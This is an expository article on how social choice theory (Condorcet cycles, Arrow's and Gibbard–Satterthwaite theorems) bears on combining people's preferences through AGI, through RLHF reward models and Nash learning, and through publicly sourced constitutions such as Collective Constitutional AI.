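# Using AGI to give effect to human preferences in the economy and in collective decisions

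## How many people's preferences can be combined, and where it goes wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If such systems come to run much of the economy and public administration, they will make or prepare decisions that people now make by shopping, working, voting and holding office. For people's wishes to still count, the systems will have to learn what people want and act on it, which is an engineering problem. Because people want different things, some procedure will also have to combine their conflicting wishes into one decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of what such procedures can and cannot guarantee, goes back to eighteenth-century France, and its main results hold whether a parliament or a machine combines the wishes.

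### Whose goals the system follows

In AI research, "alignment" means giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

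In their example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it also makes them more politically polarized. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, direct alignment has succeeded but social alignment has failed. The software is the same in both cases, but in the second, making it better at doing what Mark wants would not help. The harm in that case is an externality, an effect on people who never agreed to it and are not compensated for it.

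Korinek and Balwit also describe an ideal case in which the problem would disappear. If society had a complete ranking of all the options and operated the AI itself, social alignment would be direct alignment with an unusually large principal (the person, or here the public, on whose behalf an agent acts). The doubtful assumption is that society has such a ranking at all.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

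A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether the person states it, shows it by choosing, or leaves others to infer it. Some philosophers think preferences are the wrong thing for AI to serve. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or policy. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and doing whatever one particular person wants formally counts as one too.

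AI developers use such rules whether or not they mean to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) finds them in learned auctions, ranking systems and the training of language models, though often no one has examined them as social choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training a model on human judgments, since fitting one score to judges who really disagree is a way of aggregating their judgments.

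The best-known difficulty can arise with only three groups and three options. Suppose AI systems produce a surplus, and a country of three equally large groups has to decide whether to pay it out in cash, spend it on public services or use it to lower taxes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Cash | Services | Lower taxes |
| Group 2 | Services | Lower taxes | Cash |
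| Group 3 | Lower taxes | Cash | Services |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer cash to services, so cash beats services by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer services to lower taxes, so services beat lower taxes by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer lower taxes to cash, so lower taxes beat cash. Whichever option the government picks, two thirds of the country would prefer a particular alternative. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. It arises here even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

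A legislature can stop the cycle by voting in a fixed order, but then the order determines the result. If cash meets services first, cash wins and then loses to lower taxes. If services meet lower taxes first, services win and then lose to cash. The option that enters last always wins, so an AI system that only drew up the agenda could decide the outcome without having a vote.

How often cycles occur is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they should be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, and more common with more options. Real preferences are not spread so evenly, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

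### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad rule. In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any other rule would do better. Instead of testing rules one by one, he wrote down what a reasonable rule should do and asked which rules did it. In the form that is now standard, there are five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
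- It always produces a proper collective ranking, from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition, as in the cycle over the surplus.

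A small case gives a feeling for why a cleverer rule doesn't help. Take any rule that treats the three groups alike and the three options alike, and that obeys the fourth condition. In the table above, every pair of options divides the groups two against one, so the rule has to resolve all three pairs in the same way. If the two groups prevail each time, the result is the cycle. If the single group prevails each time, the result is the same cycle run backwards. That leaves calling every such division a tie. But now suppose the groups' rankings change:

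- Group 1: cash, lower taxes, services.
- Group 2: services, cash, lower taxes.
- Group 3: cash, services, lower taxes.

Cash ties with services and services tie with lower taxes, so in a proper ranking cash must tie with lower taxes. Yet all three groups prefer cash to lower taxes, so the third condition fails. Arrow's result is stronger than this because he ruled out only a dictator, rather than assuming equal treatment of persons or options.

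Most social choice theorists now read the theorem as a list of trade-offs, since giving up any one of the conditions makes a rule possible. The Borda rule, which awards points by position in each person's ranking, gives up the fourth condition. The political scientist William Riker thought instead that the theorem made government by the will of the people incoherent.

Another way out, which gives up less, is to ask a question on which people's preferences share some structure. If the country were deciding only what share of the surplus to spend on services, each person would probably have a favourite share and like other shares less the further they were from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces no cycles and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Some experimental evidence suggests that group discussion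 moves people's preferences towards this pattern. Dividing a surplus among rival uses looks like a hard case, though, since Arrow thought inconsistent results very likely when people rank outcomes purely by what they personally get.

Korinek and Balwit drop the requirement for a complete ranking and call an AI system socially aligned if it never contradicts the comparisons on which society generally agrees. Where unanimity is too demanding, they would accept near-universal agreement. This seems sensible for the worst outcomes, since almost everyone agrees that saving lives is good. But it gives no guidance on the surplus, where every comparison divides the country. A high threshold also doesn't remove cycles when there are many options. With ten groups and ten options arranged on the same pattern as the table, nine of the ten groups prefer the first option to the second, nine prefer the second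 to the third, and so on, yet nine also prefer the tenth to the first.

### Voting against one's own preference

So far everyone has reported their preferences honestly. Suppose the country votes on cash against services first, and then on the winner against lower taxes. If everyone votes honestly, lower taxes win, which is the worst result for group 1. But if group 1 pretends to prefer services to cash, services win the first round and then beat lower taxes, so group 1 gets its second choice instead of its third.

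Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this weakness is general. If a rule accepts all possible rankings, always produces a single winner and allows at least three different options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. With only two options, voting honestly is every voter's best strategy under majority rule.

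The theorem shows that manipulation is sometimes possible, but people may not be able to take advantage of it. They would need to know a good deal about how others will vote, and under some voting rules, working out how to manipulate the result is hard even for a computer. These obstacles seem weaker if capable AI agents vote or bargain for people, because an agent with good forecasts of the other votes and plenty of computing power could find opportunities that a human voter would miss. Some strategic voting is also unobjectionable. For example, supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election were backing a compromise they preferred to George W. Bush.

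### How much people care

The rules Arrow studied use only rankings, which do not distinguish a group that slightly prefers cash to services from one that desperately needs the cash. This missing information may seem to be the source of his impossibility result.

Economists describe strength of preference with a utility function, which gives each option a number. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, so that 3, 2, 1 carries the same information as 100, 2, 1. It is cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. Choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of these gaps. For example, someone in group 1 might be offered either services for certain or a coin toss between cash (their favourite) and lower taxes (their least favourite). If they choose services, they value the step up from lower taxes to services more than the step up from services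 to cash.

Suppose the groups answer many such questions, and an analyst sets each group's best option at 1 and its worst at 0.

| | Cash | Services | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Group 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The cycle has gone, and services win. But the analyst chose the scale for each group. If all of group 3's numbers are doubled, the sums become 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2, and lower taxes win. Group 3 would make exactly the same choices under either set of numbers, including choices between gambles, so its behaviour can't show which set is right. Cardinal utility alone does not avoid Arrow's result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes, crediting the economist Amartya Sen. Avoiding it also requires comparing one person's gains with another's.

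Scaling everyone's preferences from 0 to 1 is not neutral. If one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar, this method treats the first as exactly as well served by cheap food as the second is by caviar.

Arrow's 1950 paper assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for combining people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that everyone compares different people's utility all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He argued that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and psychological make-up, through laws that are the same for everybody. We understand those laws poorly, so our comparisons are often wrong, especially across cultures, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal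 Utility Comparisons*, also defends these comparisons and points out that economists need them for questions of equality and distribution. On Harsanyi's view, an AGI with much better psychological models than ours might make fewer errors, though people would have trouble checking whether it did.

If comparison is possible, it unlocks a famous result. Earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken it for granted that the good of a group is the sum of its members' utilities, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave an argument for it. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and so do the preferences attributed to society. Suppose also that society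 is indifferent between two prospects whenever every single member is. Then, up to a constant, social welfare must take the form

$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n$$

where $U_1$ is the first person's cardinal utility, $a_1$ is the weight on it, and so on. If society must also side with unanimous preferences, the weights cannot count against anyone.

The theorem gives a weighted sum of people's utilities but does not determine the weights. If everyone's utility can be expressed in common units, giving equal weight to equal gains makes all the weights the same, and welfare (a measure of how well off a group is) is the total of everyone's utilities. Without common units, somebody has to choose the weights, and doubling $a_3$ has the same effect as doubling group 3's numbers in the table.

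Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls both objected to adding up utilities measured through gambles, because these reflect people's attitudes to risk, which they thought had no moral significance. A total is also the same however the gains are spread. Rawls preferred to judge a society by its worst-off members, which requires comparing how well off people are rather than how much they would gain.

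### Votes and money

Countries make collective decisions without adding up people's utilities. Arrow began his paper by observing that a capitalist democracy makes social choices in essentially two ways, by voting and through the market. Voting and markets handle strength of preference differently.

A vote on a single question gives everyone the same weight, however much they care about the outcome. This can greatly reduce total welfare when a decision matters a lot to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Marc Fleurbaey and Harry Brighouse showed that weighting each vote by the voter's stake would maximize total utility. But someone would have to measure the stakes, which brings back the problem of comparing utility between people and gives voters a reason to exaggerate.

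In a market, people show how much they care about an outcome by what they give up for it. Willingness to pay, the most a person would give up, depends on wealth as well as on strength of preference. Suppose a clinic has one appointment left. A patient who earns $200,000 a year offers $2,000 for it, and a patient who earns $20,000 offers $1,000. The first patient gets the appointment, even though the second offered five per cent of a year's income and the first offered one per cent. An AI system told to maximize total willingness to pay would give wealthier people's preferences more weight in every decision it made.

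Spending also leaves out much of what people care about. Arrow distinguished tastes, which concern a person's own consumption, from values, which include views about how society should be. He held that the market takes account only of tastes; someone who wants a more equal country, for example, cannot buy one. Measures based on money can also be inconsistent. Under the compensation test proposed by the economist Nicholas Kaldor, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Tibor Scitovsky found cases in which a change passes this test, but reversing it afterwards passes too.

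The two channels also differ in how people can correct problems. A dissatisfied customer can switch to another seller next week, if there is one and they have money to spend. Voters usually have to wait for an election, but they can then remove a government, even one that their spending could never have influenced.

Any scheme for carrying people's wishes into AI systems has to do what these channels do or feed into them, and three questions cover most of what matters about it. First, does the system take preferences from votes, purchases, conversations or a model's guesses, and whose are missing? Second, what rule and weights does it use to combine them, and who chose these? Third, how can people correct the result if the system misinterprets their preferences or they change their minds? Korinek and Balwit give a reason to ask the last question even when the operator means well. They imagine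 a perfect altruist who uses an AI to carry out society's preferences. If the altruist misjudges those preferences, or they later change, the altruist has become a dictator, and without a democratic process nothing corrects the system.

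## Training one model on many people's judgments

AI companies already combine many people's preferences when they train a chatbot on human judgments. A language model trained only to predict text gives varied answers, many of them useless or offensive, and nobody can write complete rules for what makes an answer good. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a large number of these judgments to train a single model, which then serves everyone, including people who would have judged differently.

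### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start from a base model, usually one already trained on examples of good answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Repeating this with many prompts and annotators produces a large set of comparisons.

The developers then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of preferring answer $y$ to answer $z$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

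$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

$$L = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons, with $y^+$ standing for the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ for the other one.

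Finally, the developers train the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If this works perfectly, the finished model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards high scores. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal result.

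The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. If three annotators prefer one answer and two prefer the other, it assumes that all five share the same underlying scores and that some choices went the other way by chance. This is reasonable when annotators are judging which of two summaries has fewer mistakes. But there may be no shared scores for answers about abortion or taxation, in which case fitting the model serves as a rule for combining different preferences.

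### Which voting rule this is

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that, under idealized conditions, training one model on many people's judgments combines them by the Borda rule, which awards each option points for its position in each person's ranking. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

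The idealized conditions are that developers know what share of people prefer each answer in every pair of candidates, that all pairs count equally, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score is then the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals.

The proof is short. Raising $r(y)$ slightly changes the loss in proportion to the gap between $y$'s average win rate as the model predicts it and its actual average win rate. At the best fit no small change can help, so the two must be equal:

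$$\text{average}_z\, P(y \succ z) = \text{average}_z\, \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

The left side ranks the answers by Borda score. (Each answer also ties with itself here, which adds the same amount to every total.) The right side is $f(t) = \text{average}_z\, \sigma(t - r(z))$ at $t = r(y)$, and $f$ always rises with $t$. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose three annotators rank answer A over answer B, and two rank B over A. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B.

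| | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B now has the highest reward, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and most people still prefer A. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when the true figure is 40 per cent. The model gives each answer only one score, so it can't match people's preferences on all three pairs, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

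The last step of training can turn this small error into a large one. If the base model gives the three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 10, the finished model gives B about 95 per cent of the time. Without C, the same training would make the model give A about 98 per cent of the time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested the same pattern of preferences on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using colours instead of answers. In the artificial population, three in five people ranked blue over red over green, and the rest ranked red over green over blue. After RLHF, the model named red almost every time. When the researchers left green out, the model named blue.

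With colours, though, there is a case for choosing red, because nobody ranks it last, while two people in five rank blue last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule tends to choose broadly acceptable answers over ones with narrower majority support, and its critics complain that these answers are often bland. Broad acceptability doesn't justify choosing B if C is only a rewording of B, because ranking A below C then adds nothing to ranking A below B. The comparisons are identical in the two cases, so a rule can treat them differently only if it uses information about what the answers contain.

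The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two of A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and A wins.

### Near-copies of the same answer

Rewordings like C are common because language models tend to express the same few answers in many ways. How developers sample and filter the candidates affects how many versions of each answer are included, and so can change which answer wins. This gives developers a power like that of whoever sets the order of votes in a legislature.

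In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed a minimum requirement that adding a near-copy of an answer should barely change any answer's reward, and proved that the standard method fails it. They instead weight each answer by the share of all possible answers closer to it than to any other candidate. An answer and its near-copy then together get roughly the weight that the answer had alone.

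The researchers tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores both times. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how often near-copies matter in real training data.

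The remedy also depends on which numerical measure of similarity developers choose. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close on one measure and far apart on another. The proof assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-copies, but in the example above everyone prefers B to C. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still beats A, by 0.575 to 0.55.

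### Overruling everyone

A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes every score from features of the answer using the same parameters, and can't set each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can fail to score one answer above another even when everyone prefers it, which never happens under the Borda rule.

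A linear reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In one example, two groups rank six answers in nearly opposite orders but agree about one pair, and the best-fitting linear model reverses the order they agree on. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of similar losses.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example that helps explain why this happens. Suppose answers have just two features, with D at (1, 0), E at (0, 0) and F at (−0.01, 0.01). The only judge gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, so they value D at 0.5, F at 0.005 and E at 0, and prefer F to E. Training then chooses the model's weights, subject to a limit on their overall size. Two of the three comparisons involve D, and the model predicts these most confidently if it puts almost all its weight on the first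 feature. F then scores about −0.01, which is below E's score of 0.

Real training may have no such explicit limit, but disagreement has a similar effect. When some annotators prefer D to E and others prefer E to D, a large gap between the two scores raises the loss because it makes some of the observed choices very improbable. This keeps the weights small, and the pairs that affect the loss most determine how the model uses them.

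A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. They ruled it out for linear models by changing the data so that the differences between compared answers are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and are always the same size. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

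Ge and colleagues replaced the loss with a voting rule that ranks answers from the top down. At each position, the rule considers only the answers that a linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority. The rule satisfies both requirements, though they present it as a theoretical result rather than a better way to train chatbots. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that handles partial and cyclic preferences and violates each requirement less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model does.

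These proofs show that the failure can happen but don't estimate how often. Large groups of annotators will seldom be unanimous anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when a few written principles replace the voters. A model could then give a higher reward to the less helpful and more toxic of two answers.

### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. After training, the assistant mentions the grant less. Most users like its answers slightly better, but some students never find out how they could afford college.

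Comparisons contain some information about strength of preference if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose everyone values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and a person picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y) - u(z)))$, where $u$ is that person's utility and $\eta$ measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. With $\eta = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99 per cent of the time, and someone who values one answer 0.1 more than the other picks it 62 per cent of the time. If one person answered the same question often enough, we could work out their utilities.

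This no longer works once the data combines many people's choices. Suppose a fifth of the population values answer G at 1 and answer H at 0, and everyone else values H at 0.1 and G at 0. With $\eta = 5$, G and H each win almost exactly half of their comparisons. G's average utility is 0.2 and H's is 0.08, but the data would look almost the same if everyone's values for G and H were swapped, or if everyone valued the two equally. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons between two answers, from a population of just two people, may not be enough to recover their average reward.

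Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility this can cost. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

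$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\eta$ is 5. Their worst case is like the example above, but with one G and a great many Hs. Every pair splits evenly, so a method can only guess, and it will almost certainly pick an H.

Without a penalty for diverging from the base model, RLHF has a higher distortion than this minimum. The distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when $\eta$ is 5.

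The penalty can make things much worse. Suppose 97 per cent of people value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, and the other 3 per cent value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Z is clearly best, and X is much better on average than Y. But if almost all the comparisons involve Z, the rewards of X and Y depend on how often each beats Z. With $\eta = 5$, Y beats Z 3.6 per cent of the time, mostly because of the 3 per cent who favour it, while X beats Z 3.2 per cent of the time. Y therefore gets a higher reward than X, even though X would win 71 per cent of direct comparisons between them.

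Without the penalty this wouldn't matter, because training would settle on Z. But if the base model hardly ever produces Z, the penalty prevents training from settling there and the model shifts from X to Y, which has less than a sixth of X's average utility. In cases like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$. If developers choose the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion can be unbounded.

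This example works only if the answers that annotators compare differ greatly from those the base model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when annotators compare the base model's own answers, which is closer to how developers often collect comparisons.

Asking each person slightly more would recover some of the missing information. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. How long a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

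### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another response is to stop squeezing people's comparisons into one score per answer. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ over the answers that no other set $q$ beats on average:

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

The maximal lottery is also the best strategy in a game where two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer most people prefer wins the size of the majority. In the example with the paraphrase, A beats both B and C, so A gets all the probability. In a Condorcet cycle like the one over the surplus, each of the three options (cash, services and lower taxes) gets a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that, among rules that may use chance, only this one satisfies suitable versions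 of Arrow's conditions.

How acceptable randomizing is depends on the decision. A chatbot answers the same question many times, so randomizing gives each view a share of the answers. A government that decided how to divide its surplus this way would pick a single policy by lottery.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to language models. The developers replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people would prefer. They then train a language model against mixtures of its current and original versions, aiming for answers that would be preferred at least half the time over any other model's. The first experiments were on summarizing text. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a related method in their colour experiment. The trained model answered blue whether or not green was an option. When the preferences formed a cycle,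 it named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on a single colour.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, about 2.5 when $\eta$ is 5. This holds however developers choose the pairs and however tightly they limit the model's distance from its base, as long as it is compared only with other models within that limit. Nash learning achieves this because its model must at least tie with every model within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility. RLHF instead relies on scores that may come mainly from comparisons with answers the model can't give.

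But Nash learning can't find G among the Hs either, because the comparisons don't identify it. It also offers little protection to minorities. If the same 60 per cent of people outvote the other 40 per cent on every question, a maximal lottery always gives the majority its favourite answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) finds that the guarantee for the population's average doesn't extend to groups within it, and proposes guarantees that do. Nash learning's guarantee is also weak where there is no consensus, because a model that wins half its comparisons may still displease half the people on any given question. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) suggests giving users several answers to choose from.

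Another remaining problem is that near-duplicates can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are, even though exact duplicates don't. On the practical side, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that simple training of a model against itself may be unstable, and added a step to stabilize it.

### Starting from the effects on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a model's decisions do to each person. One of its cases is kidney allocation. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses which of two patients gets a kidney, and the relevant features are the patients' youth and how long they have waited. The model's impact is a pair of numbers. The first measures how much its choices favour younger patients compared with tossing a coin, and the second measures the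 same for patients who have waited longer. If someone puts a weight of 1 on youth and 3 on waiting, their welfare from the model is the first number plus three times the second.

Each person's welfare is therefore a simple sum, and so is the total. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Finding the model with the highest total welfare is then a standard optimization problem, and developers can add constraints, such as a limit on how much any group may lose. They can also maximize the welfare of the worst-off person, a criterion associated with Rawls.

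The same approach helps find rules under which nobody gains by lying. One such rule takes a vote on every choice the model will face, so exaggerating has no effect. Another is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of a person picked at random. If A and B were the only answers, the example's five annotators would get A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, whereas a maximal lottery would always give A. A single model can have the same effect as random dictatorship on average, without anyone drawing a name.

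Random dictatorship doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Maximizing total welfare does, but brings back the incentive to exaggerate and the problem of comparing utility between people. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that comparable utilities are available, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features the designers have chosen. Their framework makes explicit the choice that someone still has to make between total welfare, protection from harm and resistance to lying.

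### How close current training is to the ideal

The proof about Borda scores assumes that developers know how people would judge every pair of answers. Developers have only a small sample of these judgments, and a newly written answer may appear in only one comparison. Ge and colleagues also treat the features that a reward model uses as fixed, but these change during training. In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues still described RLHF as the standard way to align the most advanced models, but companies also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests, where there are no opinions to combine. Some companies also have AI systems judge answers against written principles.

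According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgments on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. In the example, A would win again because it beats both B and C. But a 51 per cent majority then counts the same as a unanimous one, and the minority's judgments are discarded before training starts.

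Developers also mix judgments that answer different questions. For one public dataset, Anthropic asked some annotators which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues used both sets of judgments to train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The range was wide where the two criteria conflicted, so developers could at least see conflicts that a single score would not show. Scoring such answers cautiously also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that complied with prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

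Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, is closer to the ideal in one respect. Gölz and colleagues note that it ranked models with the same Bradley–Terry fit but without a penalty for moving away from a base model, so its top model was in effect a Borda winner. They warn that a lower-ranked model could be considerably more useful to the average user, and that showing new and highly ranked models more often could distort the ranking further.

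People who dislike the result of RLHF have few ways to change it. The developers choose the annotators, the candidate answers and the method of combining judgments, and a user who was never an annotator has no vote. If public opinion shifts, the model doesn't change until the developers collect new comparisons and retrain it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest a version that would update continuously as preferences change, but leave it to future work.

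## Asking the public which rules and values a model should follow

Annotators who compare answers never see the rules that their choices imply. A developer can instead write the rules down. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model reads two answers to a prompt along with one principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices replace many of the human choices that would otherwise train the reward model. The public could also write such a list, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate one much more easily than the choices of hired annotators.

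### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit, trained a language model on principles that members of the public had chosen together. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the work in *Collective Constitutional AI* and say that, to their knowledge, the model was the first of its kind. They recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They turned away anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large share of the people such models would affect.

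The participants used Polis, an online tool for finding where a large group agrees. Polis shows each person short statements to agree with, disagree with or pass on. People can also add statements for others to vote on, and in this case they could do so after voting on 30. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

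The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no means of doing so. An AI agent that can send email could report it, so a similar exercise today would probably have to put the proposal to a vote.

Polis also sorts participants into groups. It places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then gave each statement $s$ a score for "group-aware consensus", by multiplying together the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees with it:

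$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose everyone in the larger group supports a statement but only 60 per cent of the smaller group does. About 86 per cent of all participants support it, and it scores 0.60. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports has about the same support overall but scores 0.74.

The researchers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched the number only because it made training less risky and the comparison cleaner. The lowest score on the list was 0.723, which a statement gets if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it.

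The process required much more than a majority, and either group could block what the other wanted, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. These safeguards protect only the minorities that Polis detects. If a tenth of each group would suffer under some rule and they all vote against it, the rule can still score 0.81.

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging affects the outcome because training draws on the principles one at a time, so an idea that appears three times counts three times. Otherwise, every principle had the same weight. Nobody voted on how to resolve conflicts between principles, for example when the most honest answer is not the kindest one. These conflicts were left to the model, even though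 people are most likely to disagree about them.

### How the public's model differed

About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

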